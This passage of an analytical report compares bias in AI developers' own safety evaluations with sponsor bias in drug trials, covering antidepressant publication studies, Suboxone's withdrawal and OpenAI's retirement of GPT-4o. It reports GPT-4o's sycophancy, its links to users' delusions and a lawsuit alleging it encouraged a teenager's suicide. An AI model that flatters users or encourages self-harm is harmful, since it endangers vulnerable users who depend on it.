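A company might hesitate to publish a rule limiting how far scores can fall between versions, because such a rule could have blocked several past releases. A promise not to release a model that scored more than five points below the current version in any content category would have stopped GPT-5.1 Instant over mental health, GPT-5.2 Instant over hate and harassment, and GPT-5.3 Instant over sexual content. It would also have stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash, if Google's figures are percentage points. The GPT-4o update would have passed because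 OpenAI had no sycophancy score.

The rule would sometimes have done harm. Blocking GPT-5.2 Instant would have left users with GPT-5.1 Instant, which failed on mental health more than twenty times as often in OpenAI's test. A rule could allow for this by setting a tighter limit for suicide than for suggestive fiction, and by letting managers make exceptions if they publish their reasons. Readers would then know, for example, whether a six-point fall on mental health had breached OpenAI's own limit and who had decided to release the model.

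## Sponsored drug trials: the rules and the bias that remains

A drug company that tests its own product has much the same conflict of interest as an AI developer that tests its own model, and researchers have spent decades measuring the effects in drug trials. The company, known as the sponsor, pays for the trial and usually owns the drug. Unlike OpenAI or Google, it normally has to commit to a particular test before it sees the results.

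### From protocol to publication

A sponsor that wants to show a new antidepressant works better than a placebo first writes a protocol, which sets out who can take part, what dose they receive and how statisticians will analyse the results. An ethics committee must approve the protocol before any patient takes the drug. The committee's main job is to protect participants, so it may approve a trial that is safe and honestly explained to patients even if its design favours the new drug.

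The protocol also names a primary outcome, the measurement that decides whether the trial succeeded, such as the change in a depression score after eight weeks. This prevents the sponsor from choosing the outcome after seeing the results. Under the usual 5% standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of beating the placebo on that outcome by luck and a 2.5% chance of losing to it. If the sponsor could measure ten unrelated outcomes and pick the best one afterwards, the drug's chance of beating the placebo would rise to about 22%.

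The sponsor then enters the trial in a public registry, such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov. Since 2008, the Declaration of Helsinki, an international code of medical ethics, has called for registration before a trial starts. US law allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrols, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in advance. Outsiders can use the registry to learn that a trial exists even if no article ever appears, and to compare the published outcome with the planned one.

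To sell the drug in the United States, the sponsor needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The sponsor must tell the FDA about every trial it intends to use in its application, report the results using the planned methods and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians then analyse themselves (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008, *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*).

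Section 801 of the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, with a detailed rule that took effect in 2017, requires sponsors to post a summary of a trial's results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within one year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. The summary must include how many patients dropped out, the primary and secondary outcomes, and adverse events, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026). Sponsors must post it whether or not a journal accepts the trial. The requirement doesn't cover phase 1 drug trials, which are the earliest, or small feasibility studies of devices. The European Union also sets a one-year deadline, shortened to six months for trials in children, according to *Exploring the publication gap in pediatric randomized clinical trials*.

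Finally, the sponsor usually submits an article to a journal. Many journals expect authors to follow CONSORT, a mid-1990s checklist of what a trial report should include so that readers can judge whether the trial was sound.

Greenberg Traurig points out that these reporting duties don't regulate how a trial is designed or conducted. A sponsor can meet every deadline and still test its drug against a poor alternative.

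### How often sponsors post their results

The FDA (2026) found no results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 29.6% of the trials that were past their deadline and very likely required by law to report. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to over 2,200 companies and researchers. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". The 29.6% figure doesn't prove this, because it includes all missing results, whether favourable or not. The FDA also didn't give separate figures for companies and publicly funded researchers.

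French figures suggest that companies report trial results more often than public-sector sponsors do. Among trials completed in France in 2021, 69% of those from the private sector had results in a registry within three years, compared with 21% from the public sector, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). The European deadline is one year, so these figures include results posted up to two years late.

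The FDA rarely punishes anyone for failing to report trial results. It first sends a preliminary notice, then can issue a formal notice of noncompliance and impose a fine. In April 2026, FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports two more letters in October, to Duchesnay and Addex. When campaigners petitioned the FDA to fine offenders, it agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. The law may still have some effect, since about 70% of the covered trials have reported results.

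### Antidepressants in journals and in the FDA's files

Turner and colleagues collected the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for a published article on each trial to find out what the journals had left out. The FDA had classed each trial by its primary outcome. The researchers labelled a trial "questionable" if the FDA judged it neither positive nor clearly negative.

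| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) to be positive.

Missing articles explain about half of this gap. If the same 51 trials had been reported accurately, 37 (73%) would have been positive. The rest comes from 11 trials that, in the researchers' view, were presented as successes although the primary outcome was not statistically significant. Nine of these articles left out the result for the primary outcome, and two gave more prominence to a more favorable result.

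The drugs did work better than a placebo, but the journal articles exaggerated their average advantage by about a third, reporting 0.41 standard deviations when the FDA's files showed 0.31. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether sponsors had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Rejection wouldn't explain a changed primary outcome, though, unless an editor or referee had asked for the change.

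#### The newer drugs

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the exercise for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately. Journals also accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 4 of 37 (11%) for the older drugs. (The 2008 paper gives 3 of 36, or 8%.) Journals exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, half the 0.10 for the older drugs. The exaggeration disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

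Six of the other eight negative trials never appeared in a journal. The remaining two, both of the drug desvenlafaxine, appeared together in one article. Neither had reached significance by itself, but the article combined them and used a different method from the planned one for patients who dropped out, which produced a positive result. The article gave the separate results on the fifth page of its results section and left them out of the abstract.

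Registration rules may have contributed to the improvement. The paper lists registry numbers for 22 of the 30 trials, and all 22 were published in journals, two of them only in the combined article. All six unpublished trials were among the eight without a number. But five of the six tested one drug, vilazodone, so the habits of one sponsor or the age of its trials could explain the pattern. Turner and colleagues add that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have improved reporting even without new rules. They also complain that enforcement has been lax, with more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

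### Sponsored and independent trials across medicine

The antidepressant studies can't show whether companies behave worse than other researchers, because they had no independent trials for comparison. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies funded in other ways. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

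Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion, or overall verdict, on the product. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

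For side effects, the ratio was 1.37, but its confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies could have been either more or less favourable than others. The reviewers had only four papers on this and rated their quality very low. Turner and colleagues studied only whether the drugs worked. These gaps in the evidence limit the comparison with AI, since a developer's safety evaluation is closer to a study of side effects than to a study of whether a drug works.

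Cochrane's reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they had randomised patients or kept track of them. The sponsored studies more often concealed from participants and staff who was receiving which treatment, but their conclusions matched their results only 0.83 times as often. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that standard checklists of research quality don't detect.

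### When two companies test the same two drugs

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) found 42 trials that each compared two of the newer antipsychotics, drugs used mainly for schizophrenia. Of these, 33 had funding from a drug company, and 30 of those 33 had abstracts that could be rated. The researchers replaced the drug names with "Drug A" and "Drug B", masked the doses, and asked two doctors who didn't know the sponsors which drug each abstract favoured.

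The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27 of the 30 abstracts (90%). Peer review made no visible difference, as the sponsor's drug also came out ahead in 19 of the 21 abstracts that had passed it. For some pairs of drugs, each manufacturer had paid for its own trials. When Eli Lilly's olanzapine was compared with Janssen's risperidone, the drug made by the company that had paid for the trial tended to look better.

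Two of the researchers then read the full reports for possible causes and identified dosing as one. Studies from the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, with more movement problems and no extra benefit at higher doses, but some trials allowed up to 12. Janssen's trials used lower ranges, such as 2 to 6, while its competitors consistently used higher ones. Several trials also capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, although 20 was its most effective dose.

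The choice of patients could also favor the newer drug. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when some of its rivals arrived, so many patients had already tried it. Reports seldom stated whether the trial had excluded people whom risperidone had failed to help. If the trial included them, risperidone was at a disadvantage, as an old AI model is when its test set includes cases chosen because it failed them.

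Some sponsors set an easy standard for showing that their drug was no worse than a rival. In two trials, a drug with just over 60% of the rival's effect could meet that standard. Other sponsors described favourable results in detail and mentioned unfavourable ones in a brief sentence at the end, or not at all.

Heres and colleagues stressed that they had no proof any of these choices changed a result. Only repeating the trial without the suspect feature could show that. They thought most of the problems were subtle and did not accuse sponsors of deliberately misleading anyone. They also noted that sponsored trials often had better methods than independent ones, some of which were too small to detect a real difference.

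### Do sponsors simply back likely winners?

A company has good reason to pay for a large trial only if earlier research suggests that its drug will do well. Sponsored drugs might therefore get favorable results more often because companies choose better candidates, even if every trial is fair. This could explain some of the difference that the Cochrane review found. The review's quality checks didn't measure how promising each drug had looked beforehand, so they can't rule out this explanation.

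Sponsors' backing of good drugs is a poor explanation for the other evidence. It wouldn't make papers' conclusions depart from their own results. It also can't explain the antidepressant findings, since Turner and colleagues compared two accounts of the same trials. Those sponsors also weren't very good at choosing drugs that would succeed in trials. The FDA judged only about half of the trials positive, though all 12 drugs were eventually approved.

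The antipsychotic trials are harder to interpret. If Lilly and Janssen were both backing the better drug, they should have agreed on which one it was. But each could have chosen a question on which its own drug really was better. If one drug controlled symptoms better and the other caused less weight gain, for example, both companies could report a true result that gave doctors an incomplete picture. They could also have shelved trials they lost. Heres and colleagues would have missed those, because they could examine only trials that had been published in a journal or presented at a conference they attended.

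Some of the differences between the drugs are probably real. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found that olanzapine relieved symptoms better than risperidone, and risperidone better than quetiapine. The result of a trial in which Lilly's olanzapine beat Janssen's risperidone may therefore be correct. Pooling makes it less likely that every sponsor's win was an artefact, though it doesn't remove a bias that many of the trials share.

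A sponsor can also test its drug against something easy to beat. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a 2006 overview found that most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. A placebo is often the right choice for showing that a drug works at all, but it doesn't help a doctor choose between that drug and a competitor's.

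### The same methods in a version comparison

Most ways of biasing a drug comparison have a counterpart in tests of AI models. In the table, "documented" means that a company's own publications show the practice, not that the company intended to mislead.

| In a drug trial | In a version comparison | Evidence for the AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Weak comparator | A weaker or older snapshot as the baseline model | Documented in OpenAI's choice of baselines for GPT-5.2. |
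| Patients whom the older drug has already failed to help | A test set selected from older models' failures | Documented for OpenAI's October 2025 tests, although OpenAI didn't name the models. |
| Unequal dose | Safeguards on for one version and off for the other, or more reasoning time for one | Only possible in offline evaluations. Documented in one production measurement, where OpenAI credited a fall in self-harm failures to both the new model and added safeguards. |
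| Changed outcome | A changed test or grader | Unexplained changes in the same model's scores between two OpenAI reports are documented. A change of grader made to favour a new model is only possible. |
| Generous standard for "no worse" | Calling two models comparable without stating a limit | Documented in OpenAI's description of GPT-5.1 Thinking's safety as "comparable" to its predecessor's. |
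| Selective publication | Tests that the developer runs but doesn't report | Documented in part. OpenAI states that it publishes a subset of its tests. That the unpublished results are worse is only possible. |
| Unfavourable results left out of the abstract | Declines left out of the announcement | Documented in OpenAI's blog post of October 2025. |

Preregistration would deal with some of these methods better than others. If OpenAI had published its list of tests and baseline models before testing GPT-5.2, readers would have noticed when the October version of GPT-5 disappeared from the main table of results. They would also have known whether OpenAI had skipped a sycophancy test or had run one without publishing the score. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI registered hypotheses before their study of deployment simulation, so the practice is feasible for a developer. But a company could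 register a favorable set of tests or a weak baseline and then follow its plan, just as a sponsor can register a trial with too high a dose of its rival's drug.

Suspected bias in a comparison of model versions should be much easier to check than suspected bias in a drug trial. To find out whether the dose of risperidone affected a trial's result, someone would have to recruit new patients and treat them for weeks or months. A developer that still has both model snapshots can rerun them with the same safeguards and a different grader, often within days.

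A drug company's competitors have the money and motive to challenge a trial they consider unfair. Janssen, which makes risperidone, could pay for its own trial if it thought Lilly had tested the drug unfairly. When an AI developer compares a new model with an old one, it usually owns both and wants customers to move to the new one, so no company has a strong commercial reason to defend the old model.

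Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished antidepressant trials because the FDA's files covered them as well as the published ones. Outsiders have no comparable list of the safety tests that OpenAI or Google ran on a model, so they can't calculate what share of the poor results reached a system card.

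## Suboxone tablets and GPT-4o: companies withdrawing their own older products

A drug company that pays for a trial usually wants its product to beat a rival's, but a company replacing one of its own products can gain when the older one looks bad. The maker of Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction, was in that position in 2012. It was already selling the drug in a newer, patented form when it announced that it would stop selling the tablets because young children were taking them by accident. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2026 under different pressures and gave the public a very different kind of reason.

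### Why Suboxone's maker wanted patients off the tablets

Suboxone combines buprenorphine, an opioid that eases withdrawal symptoms, with naloxone, which discourages people from injecting it. Reckitt Benckiser Pharmaceuticals, then part of the British group Reckitt Benckiser and now an independent company named Indivior, won FDA approval for the tablets in 2002. The law then kept generic copies off the market for seven years. By 2009, when that protection ended, the drug was earning more than $700 million a year, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2019). (The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, enforces US competition law.)

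In September 2010 Reckitt launched Suboxone Film, a dissolving strip with the same active ingredients as the tablets and a patent that ran until 2023. When a doctor prescribes a branded drug, an American pharmacist can usually supply an equivalent generic instead, and the FTC estimates that generics typically take over 80% of a brand's sales within six months. A generic tablet doesn't count as equivalent to a film, so patients who had switched to the film before generic tablets arrived would probably keep buying from Reckitt.

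By September 2012 the film had 70% of the Suboxone market, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. On 18 September Reckitt told the FDA that it would stop selling the tablets within six months. A week later the company announced the decision and filed a citizen petition, a formal request to the agency. It asked the FDA not to approve any buprenorphine product for addiction unless it came in child-resistant, single-dose packs and with extra education about the danger to children. It also asked the FDA not to approve any generic version of Suboxone until the agency had decided whether Reckitt was withdrawing the tablets for safety reasons.

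That last request could have kept all generic tablets off the market. A generic maker relies on the FDA's earlier finding that the branded drug is safe and effective instead of repeating the original clinical trials. If the FDA decides that a company withdrew the branded drug because it was unsafe, the agency can't approve generic copies. Reckitt therefore stood to gain from an FDA finding that its own tablets were unsafe.

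### The study of accidental exposure

Reckitt's petition and the FDA's reply are attached to the FTC's *Petition of the Federal Trade Commission for an Order* (2014), in which the commission asked a court to make Reckitt hand over documents. Reckitt relied on a study by Venebio, a firm, and RADARS, a programme that monitors drug abuse. Reckitt described the researchers as independent experts, though the FTC later said the company had commissioned their work.

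The researchers identified 2,380 cases of accidental exposure in children under six between late 2009 and early 2012, including 536 serious adverse events. Reckitt reported that, compared with the film, the risk was 7.8 times greater with tablets combining buprenorphine and naloxone, such as Suboxone, and 2.5 times greater with tablets containing only buprenorphine.

These differences are big, but they don't show that the film's packaging caused them. Reckitt had sold both kinds of tablet in multi-dose containers, yet one kind carried about three times the risk of the other. Something besides packaging must have had a large effect, or the data were unreliable.

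The film also came with better safety advice. When the FDA approved the film in August 2010, it required stronger warnings about children and told doctors to discuss safe storage with each patient. It extended nearly the same programme to the tablets in December 2011, only about three months before the study period ended.

Reckitt admitted in the petition that the case reports contained too little information about packaging or education for it to "draw definitive conclusions". According to the study summary, dated 14 September 2012, the researchers were still analysing the effect of packaging. Four days later, Reckitt told the FDA that it was withdrawing the tablets.

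### The FDA's refusal

The FDA rejected all of Reckitt's requests on 22 February 2013, 150 days after receiving them. Its staff had checked the company's claims against hospital emergency records, reports of side effects, the medical literature and information from foreign regulators. They confirmed that fewer children were taking the drug by accident. Estimated emergency visits fell from about 1,900 in 2010 to under 1,200 in 2011, although the FDA warned that these figures were imprecise. The staff could not tell from any of these sources whether packaging, education or something else had caused the fall.

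FDA staff also read 187 individual case reports, 131 of which gave the amount the child had taken. In 112 of those (85%), the child had taken at most one tablet or film. Single-dose packs can stop a child who opens one from swallowing several doses, but that would have made no difference in most of these cases. The packs might still have kept some children from reaching the drug at all. The FDA accepted that possibility, encouraged companies to use such packs, and referred the question to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. But it noted that some patients split their doses or kept them outside the packaging.

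Officials also compared Reckitt's claims with its conduct. The company had known about a child's death since June 2010 but kept selling tablets in multi-dose containers for more than two years. In August 2012 it told the FDA that its safety programme was working and that it proposed no changes. The next month it said the tablets were too risky to sell. The FDA wrote that the timing, so close to the expected start of generic competition, "cannot be ignored".

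Reckitt's medical director, Tim Baxter, replied that the timing reflected the arrival of new data, according to HMP Global Learning Network. This is consistent with his earlier certification that the company learned of the information behind its petition around 15 September. But a company that commissions a study usually has some influence over when it gets the results.

On the day of its refusal, the FDA approved two generic versions of the tablets and referred Reckitt's conduct to the FTC. Reckitt stopped distributing its own tablets in March. In June, the agency issued its formal ruling on the withdrawal, *Determination That SUBOXONE (Buprenorphine Hydrochloride and Naloxone Hydrochloride) Sublingual Tablets* (2013), which found no information indicating that Reckitt had withdrawn the tablets, or should have withdrawn them, for safety reasons.

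### The settlements and the guilty plea

The FTC's investigation took years. Reckitt at first withheld about 37,000 documents as confidential communications with its lawyers, then released about 13,000 of them. In its 2019 complaint, the FTC alleged that the company had "fabricated a 'safety story'" to move patients to the film. It also alleged that the FDA had already rejected the safety claim and told the company that the film might be riskier than the tablets.

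According to the FTC, Reckitt also raised the price of the tablets and sold the film for less, even though the film cost more to make. The FDA refused to block generic tablets, but by the time they went on sale in March 2013, 85% of Suboxone prescriptions were for the film.

Reckitt's parent company agreed to pay $50 million to settle the case, according to the FTC, and Indivior later agreed to pay $10 million. The FTC sent out about 52,000 payments totaling more than $58 million. One of its commissioners, Chopra (2019), called the case the commission's first challenge to "product hopping", in which a company moves patients to a reformulated drug to keep generics from taking its sales.

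The much larger settlements with the Justice Department also covered other conduct, such as promoting Suboxone to doctors who prescribed it carelessly. Together, the cases over the drug's marketing cost the companies more than $2 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Indivior Solutions Pleads Guilty To Felony Charge*. The department also alleged in its civil claims that Indivior had filed the 2012 petition to delay generics. Indivior settled that claim without any finding of liability.

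The guilty plea of July 2020 was narrower. Indivior Solutions, a subsidiary, admitted sending false data in October 2012 to MassHealth, Massachusetts's public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The data indicated that the film had the lowest rate of accidental exposure among children of any buprenorphine drug in the state. Soon afterwards, MassHealth announced that it would give patients with children under six access to the film. Shaun Thaxter, Indivior's former chief executive, pleaded guilty to a related misdemeanour.

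The company lied about Massachusetts and claimed more from the national study than the study could support, but the film's pouches may still have protected some children and made it safer than the tablets.

Indivior's settlement with the FTC requires the company to give both the FDA and the FTC all the relevant studies if it files another citizen petition about a drug. Indivior also agreed not to withdraw a drug after winning approval for another with the same active ingredient.

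### OxyContin and the limits of arguing from motive

The FDA accepted a similar claim from Purdue Pharma less than two months after refusing Reckitt's. Purdue had replaced its original OxyContin, a long-acting opioid painkiller, with a tablet that was harder to crush for snorting or injecting. In April 2013 the FDA decided that Purdue had withdrawn the original for safety reasons and refused to approve generic copies of it, which gave Purdue the kind of protection from competitors that Reckitt had wanted.

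Purdue had changed its tablet, and laboratory tests could show whether the new one was harder to crush, while Reckitt's claim depended on how families stored and used the packs at home. Endo also launched a crush-resistant version of its opioid painkiller Opana ER in December 2011, withdrew the original and cited safety in its own petition, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals. The FDA nevertheless denied Endo's petition in May 2013.

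All three companies stood to gain if the FDA kept generic copies of their older products off the market, yet the agency agreed with only one of them. The commercial motive was a good reason to check each claim, but it wasn't enough to determine whether the claim was true. The FDA could check the claims because it had evidence that didn't come from the companies.

### How OpenAI retired GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and the company soon restored the model for paying subscribers. In October, Altman promised to keep it available to paying adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February.

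OpenAI explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had improved the newer models' personality and creative abilities in response to feedback from GPT-4o's fans. The notice contained no safety scores and didn't describe GPT-4o as unsafe, though OpenAI could have cited its clinicians' ratings from October, which favoured the updated GPT-5 over GPT-4o.

The 0.1% figure probably understates how much people wanted the model, because most users couldn't choose it. If one user in twenty paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Users also had to select GPT-4o, while the newer model appeared by default. The Decoder points out that even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

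OpenAI officials gave another reason in internal meetings, according to The Decoder's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article. They said they found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models. Doctors had linked GPT-4o to psychotic delusions, and a support group had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving this model. People who seek out a support group aren't a representative sample, and GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for over a year, so it would probably account for many such cases even if it were no worse than other models.

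Altman had said something similar in public in October 2025, when he described GPT-4o as a model that some users loved and that "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He was promising to keep the model at the time, and didn't give this harm as a reason for retiring it.

Reckitt said it withdrew Suboxone tablets for safety reasons, but the FTC alleged a commercial motive. OpenAI cited usage when it withdrew GPT-4o, and journalists reported a safety concern. The table separates what the companies said from what others alleged and what is only an inference.

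| Possible motive | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Reckitt wanted to protect children | Its petition and the study it commissioned | The company's own account. The FDA found that the data didn't support its requests. |
| Reckitt wanted to limit generic competition | The timing, the price changes and the request to block generics | The FTC alleged this. The companies settled. |
| OpenAI saw little remaining use and had better successors | Its notice of January 2026 | The company's own account, with one usage figure. |
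| OpenAI wanted to reduce harm to vulnerable users | Press reports of internal meetings and Altman's remark in October | Altman acknowledged the harm in public. Only press reports connect it to the retirement. |
| OpenAI wanted to limit its exposure to lawsuits | Pending cases that involved GPT-4o | Inference from timing. |
| OpenAI wanted to save the cost of running an old model | Its wish to "focus on improving the models most people use" | Inference. The notice doesn't mention running costs. |

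### How long outsiders could still test it

OpenAI wrote in its January notice that there were no changes in the API "at this time". The notice itself announced none, but the wording was easy to misread. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retirement dates, the company had already told programmers in November 2025 that it would shut down "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API's counterpart to the version in ChatGPT, on 17 February 2026. Outsiders therefore lost that version four days after ChatGPT's users did.

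Some older snapshots stayed available longer. OpenAI scheduled the original, from May 2024, to shut down on 23 October 2026, and as of August 2026 it had given no date for GPT-4o's other main text snapshots. Researchers could therefore keep testing a model named GPT-4o for at least eight months after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. But OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's version several times since May 2024, so a test of the original snapshot can't show how ChatGPT's version responded to a user in the spring of 2025.

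OpenAI withdrew later chat models sooner after their release. It removed the chat versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 from the API on 23 July 2026, and those of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 on 10 August. It had published the safety scores for GPT-5.3 Instant in March, so outsiders had about five months to test that model. They can no longer rerun any of OpenAI's comparisons between these chat models through the ordinary API, even if the company publishes the test conversations.

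OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires most generally available models, but only three for chat variants, which are the closest to what the public uses. Three months is short for a careful clinical study. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown through its sales team. A well-funded auditor might use this option, but OpenAI would decide who could buy it and at what price.

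### Comparing the incentives

OpenAI had less to gain than Reckitt from making its old product look bad, and the gain was less certain. An FDA ruling against the tablets would have kept cheaper generics away from a drug that earned Reckitt $700 million a year. Only OpenAI controls GPT-4o, so a poor safety score for it wouldn't block a competitor. The score could help OpenAI persuade users to accept the replacement, or persuade critics that it had fixed a problem.

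Newer models may also be cheaper to run, and keeping several old ones available takes up chips and staff time. This could give a developer a financial reason to retire a model whether or not it is safe. OpenAI hasn't cited any cost figures for its decision to retire GPT-4o, so outsiders can't tell how much cost influenced it.

#### Keeping customers

Suboxone patients had few alternatives. Before 2013, no other company sold a product combining buprenorphine and naloxone in the United States, so Reckitt could raise the price of the tablets without losing patients to a competitor's version. By contrast, a ChatGPT user who dislikes a new model can switch to Claude or Gemini the same day.

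OpenAI had a reason to keep GPT-4o. The Decoder reports that the company credited the model with contributing to large increases in ChatGPT's daily users. It also relays a *New York Times* report that managers judged success by how often people returned each day and week. The warmth that made some users depend on the model also made them come back. OpenAI's decision to restore it in August 2025 is the clearest evidence of the pressure to keep it, since the company says it acted on feedback from paying users.

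OpenAI kept offering GPT-4o for 109 days after it published the clinicians' comparison. The FDA had treated a similar delay at Reckitt as a reason to doubt how serious the company thought the danger was. By the same reasoning, OpenAI either judged GPT-4o's risks tolerable or was reluctant to lose the customers who wanted it. A more generous explanation is that a sudden withdrawal could itself hurt people. One GPT-4o user, a former family therapist, told the *Journal* that she feared the shutdown might lead to suicides.

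#### Who could challenge the decision

The FDA couldn't make Reckitt keep selling Suboxone tablets. But before approving any generics that relied on a withdrawn drug, the agency was legally required to determine whether the company had withdrawn the drug for reasons of safety or effectiveness. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, restored it, promised to keep it and removed it again within about six months, without needing anyone's approval. No official had to check whether declining use was the real reason for removing it, or whether the replacement was safer.

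Reckitt also faced opponents with money at stake. Two days after Reckitt filed its petition, Lachman Consultant Services asked the FDA to rule on the withdrawal. The generic makers Actavis and Amneal and a group of manufacturers then objected, and several pointed out that Reckitt was still selling tablets in the multi-dose packaging it called dangerous. These opponents were not neutral, but the FDA could check their claims. Generic companies also took over tablet production after Reckitt stopped, so researchers could keep comparing tablets with the film.

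GPT-4o's defenders were mostly users, more than 20,000 of whom signed petitions. They had no access to OpenAI's data, and they wanted the model for its personality, not because they disputed its safety record. Lawyers for injured users have the money and motive to investigate GPT-4o, but they are looking for faults. If OpenAI had exaggerated the old model's failures to make the new one look better, neither group would have had both the means and a good reason to prove it.

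#### How long a check takes

Reckitt's researchers collected ten quarters of data on children's exposures but still couldn't separate the effect of packaging from that of education. A trial that randomly assigned different packs would have needed a great many families, because accidental exposure is rare. OpenAI still had both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so it could have published their mental health scores in its January notice with very little delay. A drug company can sometimes say truthfully that the evidence isn't available yet, but an AI developer that still runs both models has much less excuse.

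### Lawsuits and the risk of admitting a fault

A company facing injury claims has a reason not to make its old product look bad. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, and seven more parties sued in November, according to the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025). By February 2026, the coordinated proceeding in California included 13 cases, and OpenAI said lawyers planned to file more.

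OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. It says he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use, and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The family's lawyers say the model encouraged him and gave him instructions. If OpenAI published a test in which GPT-4o often mishandled conversations about suicide, the lawyers would probably want the jury to see it.

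US evidence law treats a repair made after an injury differently from a test done after one. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs can't use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to let companies fix a danger without worrying that a jury will treat the fix as an admission of fault. A judge may still allow the evidence for another purpose, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that.

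Several federal appeals courts have held that the rule covers the repair but not an investigation of what went wrong. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), the court declined to extend it to tests and reports made after a crash. Under that approach, a jury might not hear that OpenAI retired GPT-4o but could hear the model's evaluation scores.

The Raines sued in a California state court, where Rule 407 doesn't apply. California has a similar rule for negligence claims, but the state's supreme court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it doesn't cover strict liability, under which a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it was careful. The Raines make both kinds of claim. So a jury might hear even about the decision to retire the model, though a judge could exclude that evidence on other grounds, for instance because OpenAI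 gave low use as its reason.

The clinicians' ratings from October 2025 could be more useful to the plaintiffs. The October version of GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on self-harm and suicide, which suggests that OpenAI was able to build a safer model. OpenAI could answer that it built that model after Raine's death, that the clinicians may have rated a different version of GPT-4o from the one he used, and that an average over hundreds of replies doesn't show what caused one death.

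These rules give a cautious company a reason to retire an old model without publishing its failure rate. OpenAI's January notice is consistent with that motive, but equally consistent with OpenAI thinking low use was the best explanation to give. OpenAI has also published unfavourable comparisons, including the clinicians' ratings, while facing these lawsuits. But it left out how often GPT-4o had failed, the figure a plaintiff would most want. Nothing public shows that its lawyers influenced that choice.

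A company may have to produce a safety test in court even if it never published it, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents before a trial, much as the FTC obtained thousands from Reckitt. However, such documents often stay confidential, and if a case settles early, the company may never have to hand them over. Legislators could make companies less afraid to publish by extending the protection for repairs to safety tests that companies release voluntarily. But injured users would then lose some of the best evidence about the model they had used, and a developer could publish a damaging result mainly to keep it from a jury.

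## Outside evaluators: access, payment and the right to publish

A developer that hesitates to publish damaging results from its own tests can let outside evaluators test the model instead. But the developer usually decides what they can see and how long they have, and it often reads their report before anyone else.

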